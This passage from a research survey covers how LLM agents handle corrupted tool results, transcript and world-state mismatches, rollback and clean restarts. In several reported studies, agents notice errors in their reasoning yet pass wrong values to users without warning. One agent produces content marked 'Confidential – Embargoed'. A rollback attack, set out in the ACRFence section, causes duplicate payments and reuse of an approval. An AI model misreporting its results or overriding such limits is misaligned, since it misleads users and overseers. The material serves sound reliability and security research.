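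The adoption rate is how often the wrong content ended up in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

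Agents also accepted some results that made no sense. The adoption rate was 12.6% when the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the German chancellor, and 24.5% when the executor's numbers were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101.

The override rate measures overreliance better than the adoption rate does, but still imperfectly, because a model has good reason to prefer a search result to its memory when the answer to a question changes over time. The clearest search figure therefore comes from questions whose answers never change, where the override rate was still 53.9%. For example, all 14 models knew without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space but not orbit.

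The search test was also unusually harsh because Yang and colleagues removed the right answer from every search result, so an agent could not find it by searching again. On the real web, a second search would often turn up conflicting sources.

The arithmetic results are stronger evidence of overreliance, since the answers never change and the models could usually work them out. The four GPT models solved between 85% and 94% of the problems without the executor, but had override rates of 49% to 60%. The models caught many of the more obvious errors. Across all 14 models, the adoption rate was 56.3% when the wrong number had the right sign and 14.7% when it didn't. It was 13.0% for addition and 57.1% for logarithms, which are harder to estimate.

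More capable models had the same problem. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates between 49% and 59% and override rates between 33% and 40%.

When a task required both a fact and a calculation, corrupting both tools lowered average accuracy from more than 98% to between 20% and 26%. The override rate was highest, at 91.9%, when the models used a sub-agent's report to answer multiple-choice questions about long documents. Most of this trust in the report seems reasonable, because the models could not read the documents themselves and some of their correct answers without the report were probably guesses from only four options.

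### Noticing an error and passing it on

An agent can note a problem with a tool result in its reasoning and still give the result to the user. Yang and colleagues read the final reasoning of two Qwen3 reasoning models in runs where the models had adopted a wrong number from the code executor. The larger model's reasoning mentioned a conflict or problem with the result in 96.0% of these runs and the correct value in 64.2%. For the smaller model, the figures were 87.9% and 73.0%. The larger model warned the user in 6.9% of these runs, and the smaller one never did.

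These percentages leave out the majority of runs, in which the models rejected the wrong number. A remark about rounding or formatting counted as a conflict, and a model could mention the correct value without believing it. For the GPT and Gemini models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning. The GPT summaries rarely mentioned a conflict, but a summary may leave one out.

Across all search and code executor runs where a model adopted a wrong result, 4.2% of final answers contained a warning. Excluding one model, Muse Glimmer, the figure was 1.5%.

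Nearly every model called the code executor more often when the executor returned wrong results, which suggests that the models had detected a problem. But the executor multiplied its results by the same factor each time, so repeating a calculation gave the same wrong answer and may have seemed to confirm it. Running a calculation with a known answer would have exposed the fault. For example, if the factor was 1.2, a program that should print 100 would have printed 120.

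### Explicit errors and silent faults

In Yang and colleagues' main tests, the corrupted results carried no error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared silent faults like these with explicit errors in the same tasks. Six models, three of them reasoning models, worked on 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel agency and a trading platform. In each faulty run, the harness introduced one fault, after which the tools worked normally again.

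Three of the faults produced an explicit error: the call timed out, the tool had disappeared, or the tool rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it. In the silent fault, the harness returned a plausible wrong value, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and left out 226 in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool. A language model then read one tool call from each trial, along with its result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told which trials had a fault.

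| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The rates for the three explicit errors differed by no more than half a percentage point, although each error requires a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message more than to the content of the result.

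Silent faults did little damage to the simulated environments. After a silent fault, agents left the environment in the same final state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task, a difference that could be chance. Because the fault changed the value the agent read but not the underlying data, an agent could leave every record correct and still tell the user something false.

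Missing data can mislead an agent the way a wrong number can. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. When the tool denied access altogether, 15.3% of runs ended that way, and in 78.1% the agent admitted that it had no answer or gave none.

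In one case, an agent received only half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, although this agent had correctly added up the numbers it was given. Asking the database for the table's row count would have shown that rows were missing. But in 91% of runs with incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

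Tools in real use also omit information. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the scientific tool collection ToolUniverse, describes results that lack a qualifier, such as the species a finding applies to or the scope of a search. The call succeeds, and the agent may apply a result about mice to people. The qualifier can disappear anywhere between the original database and the agent, so the tool is not always at fault.

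### The cost of false alarms

The 26.8% in the last row of Kraishan's table is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct results that agents treated as a problem. Kraishan excluded genuine tool errors, such as a failed login, that occurred when the harness had introduced no fault, because reacting to those is correct.

Agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with silent faults, but they would have done so in some of those trials even without the fault. If they report a problem at the baseline rate of 26.8% whatever the result, the fault can account for only the other 32.0 points. Dividing that by the 73.2% of trials in which they would otherwise have reported nothing gives a detection rate of 44% for silent faults. The same calculation gives 88% for explicit errors.

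The baseline also helps correct for mistakes by the language model that judged the trials, which agreed with a person on 85.9% of the trials that both labeled. If the model tends to detect problems where the agent reported none, it will inflate all three rates in the table.

The false-alarm rate may matter more than the detection rate to anyone who has to act on an agent's warnings. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls, one of which returns a silently wrong value, and Kraishan's rates apply to every call. The agent has a 58.8% chance of flagging the wrong value, but it will also flag about 27 of the 99 correct ones. Only about one warning in 46 would point to a real fault. A harness that stopped for every warning would spend nearly all its time on false alarms, but it would miss the fault if it ignored them.

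In Kraishan's tests, reasoning models reported fewer faults than standard models from the same families, by 9.3 percentage points. They were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after a fault, but equally likely to recover. Reasoning helped in two other studies. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning versions of both Qwen3 models adopted fewer wrong results from all three tools. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, confident wrong answers became 8.3 points more common. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent wrote about it, so a model that silently worked around a wrong value counted as having missed it.

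### Claims that models check and claims they accept

In Chen and colleagues' relabeling experiments, models almost never adopted a false claim from a tool message, though Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim 83.3% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning. The low rate for tool messages seems hard to reconcile with the 68.0% adoption rate for web searches. The two cases differ in whether the model could recompute the claim and whether it had asked the tool for the answer.

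| Wrong claim | How the model received it | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step in an arithmetic problem or logic puzzle (Chen and colleagues) | Tool message added by the researchers | 0% to 3.3% |
| Result of a calculation (Yang and colleagues) | Statement by the user | 1.8% |
| Result of a calculation (Yang and colleagues) | Code executor the agent had called | 40.2% |
| Fact (Yang and colleagues) | Statement by the user | 77.4% |
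| Fact (Yang and colleagues) | Web search the agent had made | 75.4% |

The figures from Yang and colleagues are averages over six of their models.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the model could check each claim from the problem itself, and the researchers used only problems that it had already solved correctly. When a tool message said that 5 × 16 is 96, the model could redo the multiplication. Checking claims in the logic puzzles took more work because it required several steps of reasoning. A model can't recompute who the German chancellor is, so it can only compare the claim with its memory, which may be out of date. For facts, it also made little difference whether the claim came from the user or from a search. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. Web search made agents severely overconfident in their answers, while tools such as code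 interpreters could reduce overconfidence.

But the calculations in the second and third rows were the same, so the models' ability to recompute them can't explain why adoption rose from 1.8% to 40.2%. When the user gave them a finished answer, the models apparently worked out the problem themselves. When they had a code executor, the prompt told them to use it to solve the problem, and many then accepted whatever it returned. Chen and colleagues' tool message was more like the user's statement, because it was an extra claim about a problem the model was already solving. This explanation is tentative, since Yang and colleagues point out that their conditions differed in more than the source of the claim.

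The studies also measured different behavior. The relabeling experiments mainly measured whether a model named an error after being told to look for one. An agent at work gets no such instruction, and it has to act on the error as well as notice it. The Qwen3 reasoning models often wrote down the right number and then gave the user the wrong one.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *AGENTABSTAIN*, in tasks where the right response was to stop. They tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the agent should go ahead, and in the other it should refuse or ask for clarification. In one example, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version before writing a briefing on it. The file's data give the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025. On pairs with conflicting evidence like this, the models got both versions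 right only 28% of the time, the lowest score of the eight categories.

In three of the categories, the agent could see the reason to stop only after it had started work. In 74% of the failures in those categories, the reason had already appeared in a tool result and the agent went ahead anyway. Some of these agents may not have understood what they had read, but in other cases they clearly had. For example, GPT-5.4 read out a label that said "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content.

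### Attempts to reduce overreliance

Yang and colleagues tried adding an instruction to the prompts of six models. The table gives the adoption rate for each tool:

| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| If the result conflicts with what you know, check it another way | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
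| Tell the user about conflicting evidence | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare lowered adoption of wrong results most for searches and summaries, but it also made the models less accurate when the tools worked. In web search, almost all of that loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Yang and colleagues prefer the instruction to check, which did not cause this loss of accuracy. It may help more with searches in practice, because every further search in this test returned the same wrong answer.

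Kraishan tried a more general instruction, telling two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The instruction made no measurable difference. The models noticed 60.6% of silent faults without it and 59.6% with it. Sun and colleagues found in *Tools Fail* (2024) that a short warning helped models detect silent errors, but those models only had to judge a single result. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may be less effective when the agent is in the middle of a task.

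Yang and colleagues also labeled the corrupted search results and told the models to take the labels into account. Naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, lowered the average adoption rate from 75.4% to between 71% and 72%. With a label of high reliability, the rate was 74.9%. A label of low reliability lowered it to 70.3%, so the models still adopted most of the wrong answers despite an explicit warning. To give such warnings, a search provider would also need to know which results were unreliable.

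Training models to resist wrong tool results had mixed effects. The most consistent method used pairs of responses to the same wrong result and trained three models to prefer the response that didn't adopt it. This made them 1 to 5 percentage points less likely to adopt a wrong result. After training on examples of successful runs, GPT-OSS-20B became about 12 points more likely to adopt a wrong result and 11 points less accurate when the tool result was correct. Each training set had only a few hundred examples, so these findings don't rule out larger gains from more training.

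The last method, activation steering, shifts a model's activations directly, as Tsui did when studying the blind spot. Yang and colleagues first showed that a simple classifier could tell wrong code results from correct ones almost perfectly from the activations, even in runs where the model had accepted both. The models may have registered the error internally. But the classifier may also have picked up superficial signs such as the length of the number, since multiplying a short decimal by an arbitrary factor usually produces a much longer one.

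Yang and colleagues then shifted the activations in the direction associated with wrong results. A small shift lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with wrong results from 23% to 29%, without reducing its accuracy when the results were correct. A larger shift cut adoption to 3%, but the model then answered only 10% of problems correctly even when the executor worked. The other two models gained little or no accuracy from the same treatment.

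Distrusting tools in general would lead an agent to ignore correct results. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write and run code while solving mathematics problems. In one example, the code gave the correct answer, 17, but the model kept the 18 it had reached by its own reasoning. Across four models and four sets of problems, at least 15% of wrong answers came from ignoring a correct tool result. This doesn't contradict the high rates at which models adopted results from corrupted tools, because the 15% is a share of wrong answers, not of tool results.

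Their remedy uses the model's confidence in the code it has written, calculated from its token probabilities. If confidence is high, the harness prompts the model to accept the result, and if it is low, to reconsider both its reasoning and its code. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. The method catches bad code, but it can't detect a faulty tool because it doesn't measure confidence in the result. With one of Yang and colleagues' corrupted executors, the harness would prompt the model to accept a wrong number whenever the code was good.

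## When the transcript and the real state of the world disagree

A harness can delete a failed call, filter a wrong draft or relabel a false claim, but none of this undoes the agent's actions. We use "world state" to mean the files, database rows and other facts that an agent's actions have changed. If the harness removed the faulty price edit from the shop agent's transcript, the edit would still be in the file, and the agent would have less reason to look for it, because nothing in its context would show that it had edited the pricing code.

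An agent sees only the results of particular calls at the time it made them, not the whole state of the world. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) explains that most agents keep no explicit estimate of the current state. The model therefore has to infer it from its history each time it acts. If that history is wrong or out of date, the inferred state will be too.

### A false picture of a game

In 2025, the independent developer Joel Zhang built an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the agent's runs. The harness gave the model a screenshot and data from the game's memory. It also kept a list of goals in the context, and every 100 turns it replaced the record of recent actions with a summary.

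In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the player has to bring him a special item called Tea instead. Gemini mixed up the versions and spent many hours looking for the Tea, which doesn't exist in the version it was playing. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for severe cases of this kind, where false information about the game gets into the goals and summaries and can take a very long time to remove. In one example, the model planned to walk into a house and out again, hoping that a guard would move.

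The Tea error came from the model's memory of other games, not from a failed action, but it shows how a false belief can last. The goals and summaries repeated such beliefs, so the model kept reading them alongside new data from the game. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the play and looked for such errors. It read the same context as the first, and the report lists it as one source of the fixations. For a second run, the model was prompted to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, which seems to have prevented several such errors.

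### One wrong value, four transcripts

Nobody replayed the same moments of the Pokémon runs with a correct context, so we can't tell how much harm the false one did. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, by Pakhomov and colleagues at Salesforce, makes this kind of comparison. They froze agents partway through their tasks, changed either the transcript or the world state, and had a model continue from there.

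Pakhomov and colleagues first used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which the agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right item for each slot and entering it. They took 319 states from about two-thirds of the way through a task. In each one, the agent had entered a wrong item and the tool had accepted it. The wrong item stayed in the grid throughout the experiment, and only the transcript varied. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every state with each of the four transcripts, for a total of 2,552 runs.

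| Transcript | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a note that identifies the mistake and gives the right item | 65.8% |
| Edited so that the agent seems to have entered the right item | 43.7% |

Recovery is measured on the next three slots that don't yet hold the right item, which usually include the one with the mistake. The score is the share of these slots that hold the right item when the run ends.

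The two notes had the same length and position, so the 15.2-point difference must come from their content. The edited transcript also contained the right item, but it lowered recovery by 6.4 points compared with the unedited one. If the models had simply copied values from their context, as Gumaan's small models copied failed calls, the edit should have helped.

One possible explanation is that the model uses the transcript as a list of what it has finished. If a slot already seemed to hold the right item, the model would not return to it, and the wrong item would stay in the grid. This can explain at most the 2.3 of the 6.4 points that were lost on the edited slot. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the other 4.1 points, which were lost on the other scored slots.

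The note's benefit depended on including the right item. In a separate set of runs from the same states, a note that identified which item was wrong but gave no replacement made no detectable difference. A note with only the right item raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited transcript, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A harness rarely has the right answer, so it could seldom write either of the notes that worked.

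In another set of runs, the researchers corrected the grid as well. The edited transcript lowered recovery by 5.5 points when the grid held the wrong item. Correcting the grid made the edited transcript true, and the loss was then 1.6 points, which could have been chance. This suggests that much of the harm came from the mismatch between transcript and grid, but the evidence is thin because only Claude Sonnet 5 showed a clear difference. GPT-5.5 lost 6.0 points in one case and 5.5 in the other.

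The truthful note and the edited transcript differ in form as well as truth. The note is a user message that leaves the mistake visible and makes clear that work remains, while the edit changes the agent's own call and hides the mistake. Tsui's work on the blind spot suggests that models respond better to errors that come from a user, so the message role could account for some of the note's advantage. The researchers tested neither a false note nor a truthful edit of the agent's call, so their results can't separate the effect of truth from the effect of form.

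Two other features of the setup complicate the result. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna had produced the original transcripts, so the models under test were continuing another model's work. The runs also had a limit of 24 steps, and 80% of those with the edited transcript reached it, compared with 60% of those with the truthful note. But the limit doesn't seem to explain the result, because the gap between the effects of the note and the edit was already 26 points after six steps, when more than 90% of runs were still going. The gap later narrowed to 22 points.

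A wrong value can also remain without any tampering. The frozen states came from a larger set of 1,350 ordinary runs. The agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of them, and in 393 of those (37%) the grid still held a wrong item that the tool had confirmed as set. The tool had set the item, so its confirmation was accurate, but it didn't show whether the item was the right one. Likewise, the edit tool in the shop example correctly reports that the price edit succeeded. The 37% comes from one deliberately difficult benchmark, so we shouldn't take it as a rate for agents in general.

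### A database write that did or didn't happen

In their second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues changed the state of the world as well as the transcript. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code, for example to draft an email. GPT-5.5 began 65 tasks, and the researchers stopped each one just after the agent first changed an app's data.

They then set the database to its state either before or after that change. Independently of this, they left the app's confirmation in the transcript or replaced it with an error message, which stated that the operation had not taken effect and that no data had changed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued each task twice in all four combinations, for a total of 1,040 runs. The table shows how often they completed the task:

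| Message in the transcript | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

If the change was missing, the success message was false, and it lowered the completion rate by 45.4 − 28.5 = 16.9 points compared with the failure message. If the change was present, the success message was true, and it raised the rate by 48.9 − 38.5 = 10.4 points. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

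10.4 − (−16.9) = 27.3 points

The interaction measures how much the message's effect depends on the state of the database. Its 97.5% confidence interval runs from 14 to 42 points, so the direction is much more certain than the size. Half the interaction, 13.7 points, is how much better agents did with a true message than with a false one, averaged over both states of the database.

The two cells with true messages were close, at 45.4% and 48.9%. When the transcript was right about the change, it made little difference whether it had already happened.

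An agent may leave work undone after a false success message, or do it twice after a false failure message. In 40 of the 65 tasks, the change had added a row to a database. When the row was there but the message reported a failure, Claude Sonnet 5 sent the database an exact copy of the row in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success message. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 19% and 11%, a difference that could be due to chance. Outside a simulation, the duplicate might be a second email or payment.

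GPT-5.5 seems to have relied less on the message in deciding whether to repeat the request. Whichever message it received, it repeated the exact request in about half of the runs where the change was missing and in 16% of those where it was present. After a failure message, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated it in 91% of runs where the change was missing and 53% of those where it was present. Both models must therefore have detected something about the real state of the database. But GPT-5.5's completion rate still depended heavily on the message, with an interaction of 39 points, so any checking it did was not enough.

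Pakhomov and colleagues also tested six other models. The interaction was positive for all eight models and, using 95% intervals, statistically clear for all but GPT-4o mini, which repeated the request in more than half of its runs in every combination. The interaction was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o, at about 62 points each.

As in the first experiment, truth and form vary together. Only the failure message explicitly stated what had happened to the data, and the success message sometimes included an identifier the agent might need later, such as the new draft's number. These differences in content could explain some of the interaction. GPT-5.5 continued its own work, while the other models continued GPT-5.5's, and every model started without the variables from the earlier code. The researchers also had to create the disagreement themselves, because all 72 successful writes in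 the original AppWorld runs had really taken effect. Their figures therefore show what happens when a message and a database disagree, but not how often they disagree.

### Checking the world again

Re-grounding means checking the current state of the world instead of relying on the transcript. In the AppWorld tasks, an agent could open the drafts folder before creating another draft. In the shop example, it could run just one of the pricing tests to see whether it passes.

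Re-grounding is especially useful after a timeout, when the agent knows only that no reply came in time. The action may have failed, may have succeeded or may still be in progress. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studied how agents handle faults like this when an action should happen exactly once. In one case, GPT-5.4 mini received a server error after sending an email, although the email had gone out. The model treated the error as a failure to send, sent the email again and reported that the task was complete.

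Checking first doesn't always prevent a duplicate. In another case, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a release announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the account's recent posts, then submitted the announcement again. The check was sensible, but it could show only the posts that existed at that moment. The first request went through late, so the announcement appeared twice. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault and ended up with a single post.

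A more reliable safeguard is an idempotency key, a unique label the agent attaches to a request. If the service receives a second request with the same key, it doesn't repeat the action. When Claude Opus 5.5 posted an announcement on Mastodon with a key, it could repeat the request after a timeout without checking whether the first attempt had worked, and only one post appeared. This works only with services that support such keys.

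The model also has to act on what a check reveals. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on moving files without disturbing locks that changed over time. When a later event made an earlier note wrong, the agent largely failed to adjust unless it reasoned afresh before each action. Giving it an accurate table of the current state did not have the same effect as reasoning.

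This seems to conflict with Serval's counter test, in which a model without reasoning returned to the correct count within two steps once the harness supplied it. The difference is probably due to the tasks. The counting model only has to add one to the correct count, whereas the agent moving files has to work out what the locks allow.

In the same study, researchers gave an agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it. So a harness that refreshes the state should probably do so before the model reasons about its next action, because a later update may have little effect.

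### Restoring the files along with the transcript

Re-grounding shows the agent the current state of the world but doesn't repair it. An agent that has overwritten a file may not be able to recreate the original, even if it knows exactly what happened. Rollback returns the world to an earlier state.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that rolls back the files and the transcript together. Each time the model is about to choose an action, the harness saves a checkpoint:

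d(t) = (c(t), s(t))

Here c(t) is the context at step t, and s(t) is the state of the workspace, the folder where the agent works. The agent has two extra tools. One lists earlier checkpoints and what happened after each, and the other returns to a checkpoint the agent chooses. To use the second tool, the agent must write a note about what it has learned, such as an assumption that turned out to be false.

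The harness then restores changed and deleted files, removes new ones, and cuts the transcript back to the same point. It takes the earlier tool results from its log instead of running those tools again. Finally, it adds the notes from all the abandoned attempts. The restored transcript therefore matches the workspace, and the agent still has a record of what went wrong.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 long engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, it learns only the first requirement that it has failed to meet. A run ends in failure after five submissions in a row that fail on the same requirement. With GPT-5.4, they compared the full system with versions that left out one part:

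| What happened when the agent got stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It carried on from where it was | 62.2% |
| It could restore files and transcript, with a note | 87.8% |
| It could restore only the files, with a note | 65.9% |
| It could restore only the transcript, with a note | 43.9% |
| It could restore files and transcript, without a note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the transcript was the worst option, 18 points below continuing without a rollback. The transcript described the files as they were at the checkpoint, but the real files contained everything the agent had done since. Its note about the abandoned attempt didn't make up for the mismatch. This agrees with what Pakhomov and colleagues found when they edited an agent's transcript but left the wrong item in the grid, and here the agents were continuing their own work.

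Restoring everything without a note also did worse than carrying on, probably because the agents used greedy decoding and so tended to repeat the same failure.

One AgentRewind example involves Astropy, a software library for astronomers. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair the library and then catalog a set of image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. The agent repaired the library correctly but ran the catalog program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six damaged files with valid ones. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the catalog program. It kept its repairs, got the original files back, had a note about the setting and met all the requirements.

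The harness can also reset everything to the starting state and give the agent a record of the failures. In the Astropy task, this restored the damaged files every time but also discarded the agent's repairs, and none of its 26 new attempts met every requirement. Across all 82 assignments, GPT-5.4 completed 78.0% with such restarts, more than when it carried on but less than with AgentRewind. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, it completed 70.8% with restarts, 78.7% when it carried on and 83.1% with AgentRewind.

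Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already failed and let the agent continue from identical copies of each final state. It completed 30% of the tasks when it could rewind and 8% when it could only carry on.

In these tests, the benchmark notified the agent each time its work fell short. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on such outside checks to detect when an agent is stuck. In the shop example, the false line "all tests passed" would have given the agent no reason to go back. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents to rewind and abandon an unpromising attempt before it has failed completely.

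### How far back to go

An agent that goes back too far after a mistake repeats work it had done correctly, and one that doesn't go back far enough keeps the error in place. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested several restart points with agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard.

The researchers took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B, a model trained to operate computers, had failed. For each failed run, another model identified the step at which the agent first went wrong. EvoCUA-32B then made five new attempts from each of four points: the beginning, the step just before the error, a random earlier step, and a step chosen by the other model. To start partway through a run, the researchers reset the computer and replayed the agent's original actions up to that point.

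All three later starting points, even the random one, beat starting from the beginning. Their advantage was greatest when only one or two attempts counted and shrank as the number of attempts grew. This is a reason to keep correct work when attempts are limited, but it doesn't show that a harness has to find the exact step. Part of the advantage may also come from the agent having fewer steps left to get wrong when it resumes partway through.

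Many desktop programs offer no checkpoints, so an agent has to undo its mistakes through its own actions. Bang and colleagues tested whether agents could do this by putting them a step or two off course. They counted a recovery as successful if the screen looked the same as before and the remaining actions of a successful run still completed the task. The second condition catches changes that the screen doesn't show, such as an altered settings file.

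The agents rarely returned to the earlier state unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27% of cases when it was allowed two actions but only 6% when it was allowed ten, perhaps because it used the extra actions to continue with the task. Not returning isn't always a failure, since a person would often fix a mistake without restoring the exact earlier state. When the researchers showed the agents a screenshot of that state and told them to return to it, the average success rate rose by about 18 percentage points, though EvoCUA-32B hardly improved. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens a model's ability to go back.

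For complete tasks, the benefit was small. Over two runs each, adding a recovery step raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 70.3% to 71.8% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 38.8% to 41.6%. The rates of two specialized models fell, EvoCUA-32B's from 54.9% to 51.6% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's from 17.3% to 15.7%. Bang and colleagues conclude that recovery helps when it is done well and does harm when it is done poorly. That is plausible, but the changes are about as large as the variation between runs.

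Their examples show more about how a poor recovery does harm. After each attempt to go back, the harness cut the transcript to the chosen step and told the agent that the environment had been restored, even when it hadn't been. In one case, the agent was changing a font, and the transcript had been cut back to a point where the list of fonts was open. A terminal window was covering the screen, but the agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the list were still there. The failed recovery had put it in the same position as the AppWorld agents that received a false success message.

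### Actions that can't be undone

Rollback works only for things the harness controls. AgentRewind restores files in the workspace but can't undo a network request, a call to an outside service or a change to a program running elsewhere. It also doesn't restore some items in the workspace, including files that hold passwords and keys and, when the whole workspace is a Git repository, the repository's history. If the agent in the shop example had emailed invoices with the wrong prices, the harness could restore the code but not recall the emails.

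Cutting back the transcript makes such actions more dangerous because it removes the record of them. After a rewind, the agent's own note may be the only trace of an email it has sent. If the note leaves the email out, the agent may send it again.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with payments. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and completes the transfer. A later step crashes, and the harness automatically returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent then pays again with a different made-up reference number, so the bank treats the request as new and Bob receives $1,000 in total. A recipient could cause the crash on purpose if he controlled one of the services the agent uses.

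In a test with a simulated bank and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) running on Qwen3-32B, the attack produced a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. The bank checked for repeated reference numbers, which is the same protection as an idempotency key, but the check failed because the rollback had removed the original number from the agent's context. Greedy decoding isn't a dependable way to make the agent regenerate the same number, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the model's output. It would be safer for the harness to store the key outside the part of the transcript that it rolls back.

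Returning an agent to an earlier state can also restore permissions it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent uses the approval. If someone then returns the agent to the moment before the deletion, the approval looks unused, and that person can direct the agent to use it on a different customer's data. This reuse succeeded in both trials with a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine. A server that also kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

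For 12 agent systems, Zheng and colleagues collected reports of repeated or leftover side effects, including emails sent twice and customers charged twice. The documentation for one of these systems, Google's Agent Development Kit, warns that rewinding a session doesn't undo its effects on outside services.

They propose recording irreversible actions in a log that rollbacks leave untouched. After a rollback, another model would compare each new call with the log. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the harness would return the earlier result without acting again. If it differs in something important, such as the recipient, the harness would block it until someone explicitly approves a new course of action. They have not yet built or tested this system, and the model that compares the calls could make mistakes. Crab, an existing checkpoint system, takes a related approach.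 According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), it returns stored responses so that a restored agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

Even when an agent is restored perfectly to a checkpoint, its transcript can be out of date, because the outside world isn't restored too. Prices change, other people edit shared files, and permissions expire. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that most work on checkpoints concerns how to save and restore an agent's state, and separately examines whether facts that matter for security still hold afterwards. After returning to a checkpoint, an agent therefore has to recheck any outside fact its next action depends on.

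## Starting again from a clean context

In a clean restart, the harness deletes an agent's failed attempt from the context and gives the agent the original request again. The case for doing this depends on three claims: that failed attempts in the context make the next one more likely to fail, that removing them restores the agent's original chance of success, and that they contain nothing worth keeping. Experiments with small models that write short programs mostly favor restarting. But when an agent has been collecting information through tools, deleting its history can make it fail every time.

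### A model of repeated attempts

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, builds the claims about error rates into a formula. An attempt has T steps, all of which must succeed. In the first attempt each step fails with probability ε0. In every later attempt, the context contains a failure and each step fails with a higher probability, ε1. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p0 = (1 − ε0)^T, and each later one with probability p1 = (1 − ε1)^T. The chance of succeeding within K attempts is

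P(success within K attempts) = p0 + (1 − p0)[1 − (1 − p1)^(K−1)]

With clean restarts, every attempt has probability p0 and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p0)^K.

Yang applies the model to a commercial coding agent. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* gives its success rate on 500 real software issues as 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang sets p0 to 0.761 and solves for the p1 that produces the second score, which is 0.113:

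0.761 + 0.239 × (1 − 0.887²) = 0.812

If all three attempts had the original chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.239³ = 0.986. Yang attributes the 17.4-point gap to the failed attempts in the context. Assuming eight steps per attempt, the error rate per step would have risen from 3.4% to 23.9%.

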